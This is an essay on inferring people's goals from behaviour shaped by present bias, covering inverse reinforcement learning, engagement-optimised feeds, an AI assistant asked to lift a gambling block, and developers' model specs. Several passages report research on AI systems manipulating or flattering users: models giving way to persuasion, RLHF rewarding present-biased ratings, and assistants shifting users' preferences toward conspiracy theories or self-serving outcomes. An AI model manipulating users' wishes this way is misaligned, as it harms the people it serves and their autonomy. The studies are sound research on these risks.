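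A system that knows a person's long-run goal does not necessarily keep to it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used a language model to write 250 scenarios in which a person's goal conflicts with what she wants now, such as when she wants to avoid injury but also to do extreme workouts. In ten-round conversations, one copy of a second model argued for the immediate preference, while another copy, which knew the goal, defended the goal. The defender gave way more often in later rounds, and more often still when the arguments drew on invented personal experience. The test involved one model and no real users, and its instructions allowed the defender to reconsider.

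### How a lapse comes to look like a goal

To build a system that learns goals from behaviour, designers assume a model of how a person with given goals would act. The system then searches for goals that would have produced the behaviour it observed. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, or inverse planning when the system assigns a probability to each possible set of goals. In the usual model, people choose better options more often than worse ones, and their mistakes are random.

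Suppose the system considers only two possibilities, that the smoker prefers to smoke or that she prefers not to, and assumes that she does what she prefers on 80 per cent of evenings. The odds that she prefers to smoke start even. Each evening she smokes multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each evening she abstains divides them by 4. If she smokes on seven evenings out of ten, the odds reach 4⁴, or 256 to 1. If she wants to quit, more evenings like these will make the system more certain of the mistaken conclusion that she prefers to smoke.

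The system may still predict what she does in the evenings well, so accurate predictions don't rule out the error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a smoker like her to make this point, then builds a model of the chooser that allows for temptation.

### Inference that allows for present bias

The setting is a small town drawn on a grid, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place brings one reward on arrival and another a step later. The person multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), as in Ainslie's account, and chooses each action with a probability that rises with its discounted value.

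The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how they predict later choices. In both, d is 0 when a person acts. A sophisticated person also resets d to 0 when she predicts what she will do at each later step. A naive person lets d keep growing, so she assumes that she will weigh the doughnut at the shop door as she weighs it from home. She takes the shortest route to the café, which goes past the doughnut shop, and ends up going in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

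The program infers what someone wants by comparing many possible people. Each has particular values for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a discount rate, a degree of randomness and a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). The program gives every value within a fixed range the same initial probability. It then calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed route, multiplies that by the initial probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

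If someone heads for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop, the program infers that she is either naive or acting largely at random. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

In one case, someone eats at the doughnut shop on two trips and takes the long way round to the café on a third. The program, which allows for present bias, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model without present bias implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the detour was a random mistake.

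Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that could be an even split. The share of people who chose the café is also a different measure from the program's figure, which is the strength of its belief.

Two further experiments show how much the judges relied on background knowledge. When 120 people had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that she was well informed, they rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. Another 71 people, without this background, more often suggested that she had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or that she preferred the place she ended up in. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, which fits the route only if the values of the café and the doughnut lie in a narrow range.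 The experiments show that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but they can't show whether either is right, because the walker was a drawing with no real preferences to check.

Later work separates more kinds of error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies choices made by language models. It estimates their discounting, random lapses and chance of looking only one step ahead separately from their preferences.

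### The woman who avoids the bakery

A detour can reveal more than a purchase. Suppose a woman walks home by a longer road that avoids a bakery. If she simply likes pastry, the probability that she takes that road is 0.1. If pastry tempts her and she knows it, the probability is 0.6. From even odds, the probability that she is tempted and knows it rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86

That figure depends on which explanations the designers included. A third explanation might be that she has a friend on the longer road, which would make the detour as likely as temptation does. If all three explanations start out equally probable, the probability of temptation rises only to 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. Seeing her take the longer road again would help to rule out the first explanation, but not to decide between the friend and temptation.

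A naive woman leaves no such clue. She intends to walk past the bakery, but she takes the short road and buys a pastry, just as a woman who simply likes pastry would. Most people in the studies of commitment seemed to be partly naive, so the people whose lapses are most misleading may also give a system the least evidence that those choices were lapses.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from flaws

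The designers of the bakery model supplied the figures 0.1 and 0.6. A system might instead try to learn from her behaviour both what the woman wants and how her planning goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot, even if it knows what she would do in every possible situation. In their notation,

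p(R) = π

where R stands for her goals, π for everything she would do, and p for the process that turns her goals into actions, with all its flaws. The system knows π and has to find p and R. But every R fits, because for any R there is a p that ignores her goals and always produces π.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but here that favours absurd ones:

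- The woman has no goals and just behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does.
- At every moment she wants to do anything but what she does, and she always acts against her wishes.

Each of these is barely longer than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account would be longer, because it would also need to state how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

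Preferring simpler accounts also cannot distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. If her behaviour fits "she wants to avoid pastry and plans fairly well", it also fits "she wants pastry and plans in exactly the wrong way". The second account is almost as short, since it only reverses the sign of both the goal and the planning, but a system that adopted it would bring her pastries.

How simple an explanation is depends partly on the computer language used to write it, so the proofs apply only to languages that can express the relevant operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is longer, but they give arguments for this rather than a proof.

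Their result concerns systems that learn the goals and the model of the chooser together from a single stream of data, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Learning about a person's flaws from another source avoids that result, but may still not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even when a system knows exactly how someone discounts the future, her behaviour generally doesn't reveal which course of action would best serve her goals, unless she discounts exponentially.

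Their gym example shows how this can happen. Joining costs a woman 1 unit, exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. Her weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so in advance the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never joins. She would also never join if the benefit were only 15. By the long-run criterion, joining and exercising would leave her 13 units better off when the benefit is 30 and 2 units worse off when it is 15, but she stays at home in both cases.

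### Assumptions and data that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs beliefs it cannot learn from any amount of observation. These "normative assumptions" are about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what another person wants and where she went wrong.

One such assumption is that what people say about their plans is evidence of their goals, but this evidence is of little use to a system whose model doesn't allow for lapses. Suppose the smoker says she wants to quit, and that someone who wants to quit is five times as likely to say so as someone who doesn't. For the system that allowed only random mistakes, her statement reduces the odds that she prefers smoking from 256 to 1 to about 51 to 1, which is still near certainty. If the model instead allows for a person who wants to quit but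 gives in on 70 per cent of evenings, the same ten evenings slightly favour this explanation, by 1.3 to 1, and her statement raises those odds to 6.6 to 1.

Choices made in advance are another source of evidence, because a system can compare what a person orders for next week with what she takes today. Abbring and colleagues recommend similar evidence for estimating β from economic data. But people also order things they never use. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, recall that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD and returned it unwatched after four months.

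Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help reveal their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but an observer who knew whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which goal she had.

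If a system already has a correct model of the chooser, it can learn more by watching her in new conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that for one standard kind of chooser, who discounts exponentially, behaviour at two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments reveals her goals up to a constant. New environments do not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

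The timing of feedback also matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings given straight after a conversation may miss consequences that people notice only once they have acted on the advice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) raises the same concern. Researchers can also ask separately whether people like something and whether they want it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) counts AI users as dependent if, over time, they like the AI less but want it more.

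All these methods require deciding which evidence shows the person's goal and which shows a lapse. A system that always treats the smoker's statement on Monday as the goal relies on the assumption that the smoker judges best in advance, but people sometimes misjudge a craving they do not yet feel.

### Why engagement can rise as welfare falls

A company that wants only to please its users can still harm them if it misreads their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

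In their model, two systems control a user's scrolling. The far-sighted one gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive one is drawn straight on to the next item with probability p, whatever the far-sighted one wants. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The user stays for an average of 1/(1 − q) items while she is interested, and then for another p/(1 − p) because she cannot stop, so

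items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she foresees this and stays away. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

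Two of the changes lengthen her session from 5 items to 9, but one raises her benefit to 9 and the other cuts it to 1. A company that sees only her session lengths cannot tell which change it has made. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop, her sessions grow until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the longest sessions it can achieve leave the user with no net benefit.

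Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the far-sighted system's wishes are the user's real ones, and the conclusion depends on this. In their model, the user also correctly foresees how much she will benefit on average, so she never uses a feed that harms her overall, but a naive user might.

Field evidence supports part of this account. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that people spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram when Meta tested more chronological feeds in 2020. Engagement-based ranking evidently keeps people on the platforms longer, but these figures do not measure whether the extra time did them good. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which users were more satisfied with political tweets chosen by their stated preferences than with those chosen by engagement.

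*Bonsai* describes feeds that people build by stating their intentions in ordinary language. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that ranking news by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But the young Americans in that study designed feeds for imaginary people, so they had no temptation of their own to resist.

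Anwar and colleagues combine what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They give each item an "enrichment" value (its real worth to the user) and a "temptation" value, and assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. In the example below, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in choices and 0.8 in ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
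|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Short clips | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Scrolling on another site | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

The user picks the clips if she can but rates the documentary highest. A system that knew the weights could work out both values for each item from its two scores. If it recommended only the documentary, she would leave to scroll elsewhere and get 1. The best recommendation is the drama alone, which is just tempting enough to keep her and gives her 6.

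If she should be studying, which has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, the choice score of studying is only 4.6, so she would watch the drama instead if the system recommended it. The system would then do best to recommend nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend the item that adds most to expected enrichment in each round, provided the system knows every value and how likely each outside alternative is. In simulations and on real film ratings, their method did better than systems that took choices at face value or recommended only the most enriching items. They did not test it on live users. Ratings may also mislead, since someone may give a documentary five stars because she would like to be the sort of person who enjoys it.

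## What an AI system should do when a request conflicts with the person's plan

A woman tells her AI assistant to block gambling sites on all her devices for a month. At eleven at night on the twelfth day, she asks it to lift the block. She has stated both wishes, so the assistant doesn't have to infer them from her behaviour, but it can act on only one. Her request may be a lapse that she will regret by morning. It may also be an ordinary change of mind of the kind Strotz set aside, based on a new fact, such as finding that the block cuts her off from a sports site she writes for.

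### Four possible responses

The assistant can obey her latest request or enforce her plan. It can also ask what has changed and decide based on her answer. If she agreed to a delay when she set up the block, it can tell her that it will lift the block if she asks again in the morning.

Suppose that wrongly keeping the block costs her 30 units of utility, because she loses work and control over her own computer, while wrongly lifting it costs her 10, the net harm from a night's gambling. If p is the chance that her request is a lapse, keeping the block costs her 30(1 − p) on average and lifting it costs her 10p. Keeping it is better if 10p is greater than 30(1 − p), which means

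p > 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75

With these numbers, the assistant should lift the block even if the request is twice as likely to be a lapse as not. For a woman who might gamble away her rent, the harm from wrongly lifting the block might be 90, which would lower the threshold to 30/(30 + 90), or 0.25. The size of each harm depends on which of her wishes count towards her welfare, which the formula does not determine.

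Asking for a reason helps if her answer is informative. Suppose p, the chance of a lapse, is 0.8, and that a woman who has changed her mind gives a convincing reason 80 per cent of the time, while a woman having a lapse gives one 40 per cent of the time. The assistant should lift the block after a convincing reason, which lowers the chance of a lapse to 0.67, and keep it after an unconvincing one, which raises the chance to 0.92. She then loses 4.4 units on average, compared with 6 if the assistant keeps the block without asking. The benefit disappears if she learns which reasons work. A long argument is also risky because the assistant may give way, as the model in Kelley and Riedl's test increasingly did.

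Now suppose she loses 4 units by waiting until morning if she has truly changed her mind. Suppose also that nine in ten lapses pass overnight, so waiting reduces her average loss from a lapse from 10 units to 1. The table shows her expected loss from each response.

| Chance of a lapse | Lift the block | Keep it | Ask, then decide | Wait until morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 24 | 2 | 3.4 |
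| 50% | 5 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 9.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Waiting is best whenever the chance that her request is a lapse is between about 31 and 96 per cent, so the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate. Whether she asks again in the morning also helps show whether she has changed her mind. If everyone who has truly changed their mind asks again, and only one lapse in ten lasts until morning, a second request lowers the chance of a lapse from 80 to 29 per cent. These results assume that waiting does little harm. If she has an article due at midnight, a delay is as bad for her as a refusal.

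How the delay should work depends on why she lapses. If late nights trigger her craving, as cues do in Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, she may be calm and able to decide by breakfast. But if she is present-biased whenever the pleasure is immediate, she will repeat the request at breakfast and start gambling, because the gambling sites are open then too.

For her, the delay has to come between asking for access and getting it. Suppose a session of gambling brings 12 units of pleasure at once and 22 units of harm later, and that her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1. Gambling now is worth 12 − 11 = +1 to her, but gambling tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (12 − 22) = −5. If the block always comes off a full day after she asks, and she foresees that she would then gamble, she has no reason to ask.

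A delay may also spare her the strain of resisting. If she can lift the block at any moment by asking, gambling is still an option, and in Gul and Pesendorfer's model she loses utility by resisting it even if she never asks. With a delay, she can't gamble tonight, whatever she says to the assistant.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one. Both of the woman's requests are user instructions, so on a plain reading the assistant should lift the block. She could not prevent this by telling it on the first of the month to ignore later requests, because that would be a user instruction too.

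A developer could prevent this by building a blocking app on one of OpenAI's models and telling the model to apply a one-day delay, an instruction that would outrank the woman's request. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Laibson's model of employers suggests that competition could also reward strict apps, as long as people choose an app by how satisfied its existing users are.

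OpenAI gives its reasons in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and it sees benefiting humanity as its own goal, which its models should not pursue independently. It also promises to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but none of the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerns the order of instructions.

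Anthropic relies more on its models' judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the company's Claude models to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, including her "long-term flourishing". It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the document treats the case differently if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

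Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism and moralising, and they want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, even after it has told her it disagrees. In the blocking case, concern for her long-term flourishing may favour keeping the block, while respect for her autonomy favours lifting it, and they do not rank the two. They want Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions that restrict it, but their example is a message that may not come from the company it appears to come from. That is a different problem from a user who reverses herself, so the principle does not clearly favour keeping the block. As with OpenAI's models, a company that builds a product on Claude can stop users from changing certain settings.

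### Why immediate ratings favour the latest request

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but training can make a model behave differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce answers that people rate highly. At five past eleven, gambling is worth +1 to the woman and a refusal is worth nothing. If she rates her assistant then, she will rate it higher for lifting the block, although this leaves her 10 units worse off by the long-run criterion. A model trained on many such ratings would learn to serve people's present bias.

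Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found a small difference of this kind. They showed 198 people pairs of answers to personal questions, in which one answer gave a verdict and the other helped the user think the matter through. People picked the less directive answer 46 per cent of the time when choosing by immediate preference, and 53 per cent of the time when asked which answer would better help them form their own view. The 53 per cent could be an even split, but the gap between the two figures is unlikely to be chance. An automated scoring model of the kind developers use in training also gave the least directive models the lowest marks for quality.

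Immediate ratings can mislead even when people have no present bias, because they may not yet know how an answer will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping chatbots. A customer who wants an 8K television may be pleased to hear that a model in stock has 8K resolution, and discover only after buying the television that it doesn't. When the researchers trained chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation, the ratings rose but customers' purchases suited them less and less.

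Their remedy is to have the rater wait to see what happens next before giving a rating. A language model simulates what the customer decides and how the purchase turns out. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by exaggerating its features, so it gains less from raising false hopes. Language models played both the customers and the raters during training.

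Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Just after the conversation, people rated the two almost the same, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second.

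Hindsight feedback on the gambling block would mean asking the woman a day or a month later whether the assistant did the right thing. Her answers would be harder to interpret than the shoppers', because the experimenters had set the shoppers' requirements. If she got access and won, she may be glad only because she was lucky, and if the assistant refused, she will never know what she would have lost. When she is asked also matters, because Keinan and Kivetz found that people regretted older acts of restraint more than recent ones.

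### When nobody has stated a plan

The woman had told her assistant what she planned, but a user who asks for help with a problem usually hasn't said whether she also wants to be able to solve such problems herself. Help she welcomes now may leave her less able to solve them.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction or reading problems, some with GPT-5 available beside the questions and others without it. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

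| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group against control) | Skipped (AI group against control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% against 74% | 20% against 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% against 77% | 10% against 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% against 89% | 8% against 1% |

In both fraction experiments, people given the AI solved more problems than the control group when they could use it, but fewer when they couldn't. They also gave up more often without it, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

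The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. The second experiment avoided this flaw by using a pretest without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards, so the effect may last only a few minutes. Some participants may have done worse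 because they were annoyed at losing the help.

Evidence from schools suggests that the harm can extend beyond a single short session. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a study of about 1,000 high-school students in which Bastani and colleagues gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48 per cent better during practice than students without access, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without AI. Liu and colleagues report that a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

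None of this shows that giving answers is wrong. Many people who ask for an answer don't want to learn the method, and Liu and colleagues' participants had volunteered for a short paid task. But a student may tell her assistant in September to give her only hints, then demand the answer the night before an assignment is due. Giving her the answer would please her but might lower her exam mark.

People may also come to rely on AI for decisions more than they want to. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude over almost four years. The odds that a given person's personal questions sought a verdict, rather than help reaching her own, rose by about 40 per cent a year. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more.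 Nineteen said they intended to seek its verdicts less.

Cheng and colleagues did not check whether the nineteen kept to this resolution. The analysis may also have prompted it by describing the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would want the first to describe them. One participant said that she tended to let the AI decide when she was under stress but preferred to work things out for herself in normal times. If she asked her assistant in a calm week to stop giving verdicts, she would probably ask for one the next time she was under stress, and that request would be like the gambler's.

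An assistant can respond to a user's wish to work a matter out herself if it knows about that wish. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted this. Telling them only to think about the user's long-term goals was not enough. When three leading models had to guess what the user wanted, they chose a fast answer about half the time.

### Whether keeping the block is paternalistic

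An adult may reasonably resent an AI system that refuses to open a legal website, even if she asked it earlier to block the site. Her request makes the block different from one that a company or government imposes, because the assistant is not imposing its own view of what is good for her. But she no longer wants the block when she asks for the site, so an assistant that enforces it is still choosing between her wishes. A delay she agreed to in advance is easier to defend, because she can still reach the site and knew how long she would have to wait.

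The assistant might also refuse to lift the block but leave her able to switch it off herself with some trouble. Suppose this reduces her loss from a mistaken refusal from 30 to 5. It also weakens the block, and if she switches it off in half of her lapses, her average loss in a lapse is 5 as well. Her expected loss from a refusal is then 5 whatever the chance of a lapse, compared with 10p if the assistant lifts the block. The assistant should therefore refuse when p is above 0.5, a lower threshold than before, because a mistaken refusal now does her less harm.

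The assistant may also mistake a change of mind for a lapse. Her original request does not prove what she wants, since many gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study accepted both a contract to go more and a contract to go less. If the assistant treats every request to lift the block as a lapse, it will never find out how often it is wrong. If it imposed a delay, it could record what proportion of her late-night requests she repeated the next day and use that to estimate p. It would still be assuming that she judges better in the morning.

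### When the assistant shapes the wish it serves

So far, the woman's wishes have not depended on what the assistant does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant that can change what its user wants. In their opening example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

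Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time t by θₜ, which the system's actions can change. One way to train the system is to score each action by the preferences the person has at that moment, so that it maximises

R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + ...

where R is the reward that the person's preferences assign to an action a. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, and the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. After three steps the total is already +100, so the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over long periods have this kind of incentive.

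Scoring every action by the person's initial preferences, θ₀, removes the system's incentive to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system meets him, it will show them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They give the similar example of a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and then keeps encouraging that thinking.

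An assistant could mishandle the gambling block in either way. If it were trained to maximise the woman's satisfaction at each moment, it might persuade her that gambling is harmless, and she would then stop asking for blocks and enjoy her evenings more. An assistant that served only the wishes she had on the first of the month would keep the block even after she had really changed her mind.

Simply making the system more short-sighted does not help either. A system that optimizes only for the next few minutes has less incentive to change her views over several weeks, but Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. They compared eight ways of defining the system's objective. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could not act in many situations.

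*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes personal AI systems that imitate a single user's values, so that their goals match the user's as far as possible. Such a system might be less likely to serve a company at the user's expense. But the designer would still have to choose which version of the user to imitate, because a faithful copy of the woman at eleven o'clock would lift the block, while a copy of her on the first of the month would keep it.

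Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. They suggest that designers look for acceptable compromises instead of a single correct objective. An agreed delay could be one, but only if the assistant's training doesn't favor either decision. If training rewards the assistant when the woman drops her request, or when she repeats it, the assistant may learn to spend the intervening hours talking her into that answer.
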